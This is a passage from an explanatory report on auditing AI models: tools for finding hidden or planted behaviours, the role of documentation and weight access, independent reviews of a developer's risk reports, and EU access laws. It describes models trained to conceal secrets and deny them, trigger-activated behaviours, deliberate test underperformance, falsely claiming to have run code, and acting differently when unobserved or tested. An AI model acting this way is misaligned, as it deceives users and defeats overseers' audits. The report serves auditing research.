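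The scores therefore measure a tool and an investigator together. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might learn much more from the same activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Weight access can also help a great deal in individual cases. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from one in 16 to eight in 16, although the helped versions of prefilling and text completion both reached 15.

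### Secret words and traces of cats

An earlier experiment with simpler secrets gave a similar ranking. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow coded instructions in its prompt, and a third to answer as if the user were a particular gender. All three learned to deny having this information. A small AI auditor then tried to guess each secret.

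When the auditor asked directly, it found the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time using prefilling or user sampling. White-box tools also helped in those two cases, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret internally, so its activations at that moment may not contain the secret. Almost none of the tools helped the auditor find the secret word.

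In an earlier draft, white-box tools worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then retrained the word and gender models, two of the three kinds they studied, with ten times as many unrelated conversations as examples of the secret, and the white-box tools lost their advantage. The original training had included so little else that the secret affected these models' activations all the time.

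Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this effect directly in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and looked at the first five word pieces of each text. For each position j they averaged the difference between the activations,

δ_j = h_j(after fine-tuning) − h_j(before).

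The researchers translated the activation difference into words, and also added an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model, from the subliminal learning experiments, had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The words translated from its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An AI investigator given these results and five questions to the models identified at least the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best investigator with only chat access did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. This is the clearest advantage for weight access in any of these experiments, though the method requires the weights from both before and after the fine-tuning.

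The trace seems to come from overfitting to a narrow dataset. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their investigators could, on average, no longer identify more than the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that models with one planted behaviour may be poor stand-ins for commercial models.

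Sheshadri and colleagues say the same of AuditBench. A behaviour that a model picks up from many sources during a long training run may be spread more thinly through its weights and be harder to find. OpenAI's models, for example, did not learn their goblin talk from 3,000 demonstrations of it. If such behaviours are harder to find, success rates on real models would be lower than the ones above for every kind of access, and nobody knows whether the tools would rank in the same order.

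### Newer methods that use the weights

Several methods published since then get more out of weight access. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models not used in its training. On AuditBench it reached 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. That 53% differs from the 58.0% above, possibly because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of their models after finding a mistake in the training data. The top two results are therefore too close to rank.

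The add-on also tends to report one of the behaviours it was trained on when applied to a model that has none of them. In another test, it described 16 of a model's 52 planted habits but never the hidden aim behind them, which was to get high scores from the scoring system.

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to remove that obstacle in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September. They take a public model that they trust and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

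Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

over all prompts x and layers. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not anything that only a rare cue sets off. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and looks for the ones where they still disagree.

One audited model recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor can get close to the cue without guessing it. The method also ranked the most relevant prompts near the top for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests.

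The method did much worse on behaviour that nobody had planted for a test. For a DeepSeek model that the researchers suspected of political censorship, none of the ten highest-ranked groups concerned the sensitive topics. The researchers had also included some of the 518 groups because they knew those groups lay near a cue, and all the suspect models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. If the cue is an arbitrary string of characters, the method can't lead an auditor to it, because ordinary prompts won't come near it.

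In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They let only a random share of the trainable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency picks up the behaviour under this restriction, while a model without it mostly can't.

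One study tested query-based attacks and limited fine-tuning on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. Ten query-based attacks, including prefilling, drew out the bad behaviour no more often from these models than from harmless controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five from their controls. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models, chosen because their behaviour was clear, from the model they were built on.

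The most encouraging result involves a behaviour that nobody planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, but only in response to unusual prompts. Fine-tuning the model on examples of this behaviour, with only 5% of the trainable weights allowed to change, produced 64% of the effect of fine-tuning all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever drawn out of the model.

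The auditor has to suspect the behaviour before using the method, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested these tools, which turn a model's activations into readable text, on tasks such as catching a model that had silently made something up. Every score improved early in the tool's training, but some got worse with longer training.

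### Nobody has tested documentation

None of AuditBench's 13 tool sets includes written documentation, such as a model card, a description of the training data or a table of test results. No published experiment seems to have compared auditing with and without such documents, so the laws that require documentation do so without direct evidence of how much it helps an auditor find hidden behaviour.

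The nearest comparisons involve the training data itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) lists analysis of the training data among the techniques that worked in the human game, in which three of four teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a later game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate in every recipe, among dozens of other oddities. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that when auditors had no training data, the autoencoders found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times as often as other methods. With the data, a keyword search found it in seconds, though such a search works only when the data states the secret in words.

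A document contains less information than the data, but it might still help an investigator think of the right hypothesis, which AuditBench's investigator often failed to do. If a technical file recorded that many users in the training conversations worked at Anthropic, an investigator would have a good reason to pose as an Anthropic employee.

Researchers could test this with little new work, because the AuditBench models and investigator are public. For each model, someone would write the file an honest developer might write, covering the architecture, the sources and subjects of the data, and the scores on standard tests. The writer must not know the planted behaviour, because they could then give it away in the file. Half of the investigators would get both the file and ordinary chat access, and the other half would get only chat.

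## What is documentation still needed for, and what else should outsiders have?

Suppose two firms use the same hiring model, with identical weights, and it marks down applicants with a gap in their CV. At one firm nobody has noticed. At the other, an analyst warned the managers in a memo a year ago, and they kept the model because replacing it would have cost too much. Every test of the model and every study of its neurons would give the same result at both firms. A court deciding which firm behaved worse would need the analyst's memo.

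### What only documents and insiders can supply

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might ask to see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its parts connect, without the weights) and the trained model. They conclude that many different models can result from the same data, procedure or skeleton, so none of these can show how a system behaves. Only access to the trained model avoids this problem. But the trained model doesn't show how its developers reasoned, and intent matters to blame in much of US law.

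Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave five times as much weight to "reactions", such as the angry face, as to likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Outsiders could in principle have measured how far the feed favoured angry posts, but they could not have worked out from the feed what the staff knew, or when.

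The factor of five is also an example of what documentation conveys well. A person chose it, so someone could write it down and others could object to it.

Answering questions about data rights also requires records. If a model recites a page of a novel, the novel was almost certainly in its training data, but the recital doesn't show whether the developer had a licence. The novel may also have been in the training data even if the model never recites it. For some questions about data, an auditor needs the data as well as a description. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. A developer who had missed this material would have left it out of an honest description of the same datasets.

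Developers are also the main source on their own mistakes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several admissions from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run. It had also let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. Someone who tested the finished models would have had little chance of discovering any of this.

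A developer can disclose only the mistakes it has found, though. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so an honest document written during those months would have left it out.

Documents can also make other kinds of investigation more efficient. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for everything around the model, including code, data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They note that fine-tuning a model to look for hidden abilities takes carefully chosen settings, which developers may spend weeks or months finding. An auditor who has those settings can start work at once. Auditors who know that a company has tested its safeguards only in English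 can begin with other languages.

### How much of the model should an auditor see?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and exposes little of the company's technology. Auditors can also run the same audit on competing products and on new versions with a different architecture. Cen and Alur compare this with auditing a firm where people make the hiring decisions. An auditor would have to gather everyone involved and have them judge invented applications, and those people could easily pretend to be fairer than they are, while an AI system can go through thousands of applications in an afternoon.

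The claim that test results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

New York City already requires testing of automated hiring tools. Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law doesn't require anyone to explain how the tool works.

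Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career gap and selects 25% of everyone else. If 10% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have a gap, the tool selects 22.5% of the men and 20% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 20/22.5, or 0.89. US regulators have traditionally treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this tool would look acceptable despite its absolute ban on career gaps. The audit tests the right model on real applications, but it measures only what the law requires.

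Casper and colleagues consider query access inadequate for a rigorous audit. Auditors choose which inputs to try based on their own ideas about what might go wrong. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

One of their examples is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Testers who find no flattery in 1,000 conversations have shown only that it didn't happen in those conversations. With access to the model's internal activations, they could train a small classifier to tell from them whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information to adapt to, which is stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way. But a classifier may fail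 just because it is a poor one, and a large language model almost certainly does represent something as obvious as a user's stated politics.

Experiments since then partly support this position. Weight access gave no overall advantage on AuditBench, but some later methods that depend on it have done better.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur also say that query access is not always sufficient, and recommend adding other information where the question requires it. Their main reservation is that a regulator with hundreds of systems to check can't design a separate investigation around the inner workings of each one.

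### Should AI be judged like medicine?

Outsiders may not need an explanation of a system if testing can establish that it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medical AI in the Hastings Center Report in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that accuracy, shown by experiment, should matter more than whether a system can be explained, and that regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which it has passed such tests.

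He also had a good reason to distrust explanations. Medicine has a long record of treatments that made sense in theory and failed in trials. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but in a randomised trial of two of them, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An AI auditor with a convincing account of a few neurons could be wrong in much the same way.

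The comparison works best for a model with one narrow task and frozen weights. A hospital that uses a program to detect diabetic eye disease can test it on photographs from its own patients and cameras, then keep using that exact version. It could reasonably accept the program on that evidence without knowing how it works.

Trial evidence is weaker for general-purpose chatbots than for medicines because chatbots can change after testing. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a ten-year-old trial still applies to a tablet made today. But a company can change a chatbot's weights, system prompt or filters in an afternoon. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model flatter users. Freezing each version and repeating the tests after every change would deal with this, but would take time and money.

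Making a trial resemble actual use is harder for an AI model than for a drug. A trial of a blood pressure drug recruits people with high blood pressure and gives them the dose that doctors will prescribe. People use a chatbot for whatever occurs to them, and some try to make it misbehave, whereas nobody searches through millions of patients for the rare one whom a painkiller would poison. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a tablet can't do.

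Drug regulators don't rely on trials alone, either. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients could still affect up to one in 1,000, so doctors and manufacturers keep reporting side effects after approval. Manufacturers must also document how they make the drug. London's argument is a good reason not to require an explanation of every AI system, but it doesn't justify doing without records.

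### Patents and deposited samples

Patent law has dealt with hard-to-describe inventions for much longer than AI law has. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In 2020, in case T 161/18, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office considered a method that used a neural network to calculate blood pressure in the aorta from a measurement taken elsewhere in the body. According to the application, the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board found this insufficient because the application did not disclose which data were suitable or supply even one suitable dataset. In 2022, in case T 1191/19, another board objected that an application for a machine-learning method of choosing personalised treatments gave no example of training data and no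 minimum number of patients.

These decisions fault the applicants for describing the recipe too vaguely, and don't require anyone to describe the learned function. A fuller recipe would probably have satisfied the boards, since a skilled person only needs to make a network that does the job, even if it answers a few odd cases differently from the inventor's. Those differences matter to a job applicant rejected by a particular hiring model, because theirs may be one of the odd cases.

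Patent law's treatment of living things is a closer precedent. An inventor who isolates a new strain of bacteria from the soil may be unable to describe it well enough for anyone else to obtain it. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the inventor can deposit a sample with a recognised collection, and every member country accepts that one deposit. The collection must keep it for at least 30 years. European rules let applicants restrict access to samples to an independent expert until the patent office grants the patent.

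A deposit of weights could work similarly. A trusted body would hold the exact file for each released version, together with its hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if any weight did. If a model harmed someone and the company had since replaced it, investigators could still run the old version and apply tests that nobody had thought of when it was released. Weights are easier to preserve than bacteria because digital files can be copied exactly, while a living culture can mutate or die.

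The body would still have to confirm that the public was using the deposited version. It would also need the system prompt, filters and tools, since these affect what users see. The deposit would preserve the learned function, but it would not describe that function or provide information about the developer's intentions or rights to the data.

European patent rules reflect the same limitation for bacteria. An applicant who deposits a strain must also supply any relevant information they have about its characteristics. By contrast, the AI Act's exemption for open models lets developers release the weights instead of providing most of the documentation. The patent rule seems better suited to AI, because it requires people to write down what they know without requiring them to know everything.

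### What changes when a reviewer sees the private version

Deposited weights would help answer questions about a model, but outsiders need access to a company's records and staff to check its claims about its own safety. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several such claims by Anthropic.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion with only the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

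METR thought the conclusion was right, but the document did not justify it. A reader who checks only whether a document's statements turned out to be true would miss this.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

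Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read every published page could therefore still have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The report's structure also makes it hard to judge from outside. One of its main claims is that severe, broad misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular training process and the alignment tests. Each of these is rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that each line of evidence would miss such a problem 30% of the time. If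 the misses were independent, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all had the same cause, such as a model that hid its aims whenever it suspected a test, the figure would be 30%. Readers need to know how much the four lines of evidence depend on one another, and that takes more detail than a summary can give.

In mid-October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would be an improvement, but Anthropic's own understanding has large gaps that access to staff and records can't close.

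METR's next project showed both the value and the limits of such access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording of the August report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

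The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

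Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so even this unusually deep access did not include all the routes.

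### Legal powers to look further

European authorities can sometimes demand more than documents. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

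For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. That order makes more sense for ordinary software, where the code contains the rules, than for a neural network, whose treatment of career gaps would be in the weights.

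Annex VII comes closer to what an investigator would need, because it lets certifying bodies see the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort. But providers of CV-sorting tools generally assess their own compliance, so a certifying body would rarely be involved.

People affected by a decision have different rights. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that European data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the firm claimed that this information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection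 authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A firm can produce such an answer for any model, however opaque, by changing one input and running the model again. "With an income €300 higher, you would have been accepted" is a true statement about the learned function, but it doesn't describe the mechanism and may be one of many such statements. A firm could mention income and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the result. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations found only by changing inputs often fail to identify what causes an output. An applicant who wanted to challenge the decision would therefore be better off if an independent person could run the model too.

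### Proposed levels of access

Neither the laws nor the companies' voluntary commitments specify precisely how much access is enough. In the code of practice for general-purpose models, companies commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make this more concrete. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model, have a limited view of its internal activity and receive substantial information. At the highest, they have full access to activations and gradients and receive comprehensive information.

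The levels combine model access with documentation because each makes the other more useful. Information about training data, for example, ranges from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown of the dataset and controlled searches of it. Evaluators also need enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, which was enough to look for obvious problems but hardly enough to design a new test.

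In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on how much confidence an audit can justify. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and state what each could miss. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
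| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs and data; staff interviews | Problems in systems not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

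Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's autumn assessment lasted about eleven weeks and included the staff interviews and internal records that AAL-2 involves, but not the hands-on access to models.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A large company runs many models at once, so an accurate audit of its public chatbot may still miss a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions.

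Even the highest levels would not produce a description of the learned function. The paper's sample conclusions are, for example, that auditors confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, or that its computing records show no large undisclosed training runs. Deeper access makes it harder for a company to mislead an auditor, but it would not explain what even a cooperative company can't.

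### What access costs

The most serious risk of giving outsiders access to a model's weights is a leak. Copying the 65 GB of Qwen3-32B over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine minutes. Alibaba gives that model away, but a company that sells access to its model could lose much of the model's value, and nobody can recall a stolen file. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so a thief could soon have a version with few safeguards.

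Partial access can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see the model's probabilities for the next word may be able to work out the size of its internal layers. The model calculates these probabilities from 50,000 or so word scores, which it gets by multiplying a much shorter internal list of numbers by a fixed table. If that list has 4,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent directions, which an evaluator can count by collecting enough sets of scores.

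Auditors don't always need a copy of the weights. A company could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run interpretability tools, calculate gradients or fine-tune the model through a controlled interface. Under another proposal, auditors would develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules. Controlled interfaces are hard to design, because one flexible enough for a thorough audit may also let someone reconstruct the model.

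Trade secrets are a weaker argument against access to the model than companies might suggest. Documentation rules ask developers to describe the training procedure, which Cen and Alur consider arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial model. Ordinary query access reveals much less about that procedure. A company that is willing to give a regulator a detailed account of its training therefore can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to stop the same regulator from testing the model.

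The supply of skilled people may be the tighter limit. Company staff have to set up secure access and answer questions, which takes them away from other work. Few people can search a model's activations for a hidden behaviour, and companies compete with auditors to hire them. Auditors who depend on the companies they examine for income may also hesitate to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and setting waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies. Small firms that sell CV-sorting tools could hardly pay for even the cheapest of these audits. A standard test like New York's, with better questions, would be more realistic for them.

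What outsiders should ask for therefore depends on what they want to know.

| Question | Documentation | Testing | Weight access | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is this for? | The best source, since the developer decides the intended use | Shows what the model can do, whatever the developer intended | Adds little to testing | Adds little |
| Was the data lawful? | Essential, and more reliable if someone can check the records and the data | Can show that the model repeats a text, but not whether there was a licence | Makes it easier to look for repeated text | Adds little |
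| Will it fail here? | Helps if the developer tested similar cases and reported the failures | The best source if the tests resemble real use | Allows more precise tests, searches for failures and checks on a frozen version | May reveal a cause that suggests new tests |
| Why did it do that? | Gives the reasons for the design, but not for one output | Shows which changes to the input would change the output | Helps locate the information that the model used | The only route to the mechanism, but accounts are partial and can be wrong |
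| Is anything hidden? | Reveals only what the developer knows and discloses | Finds common behaviours but can miss those with rare cues | Offers more ways to search, with no guarantee of success | Sometimes finds clues, but can't yet rule anything out |
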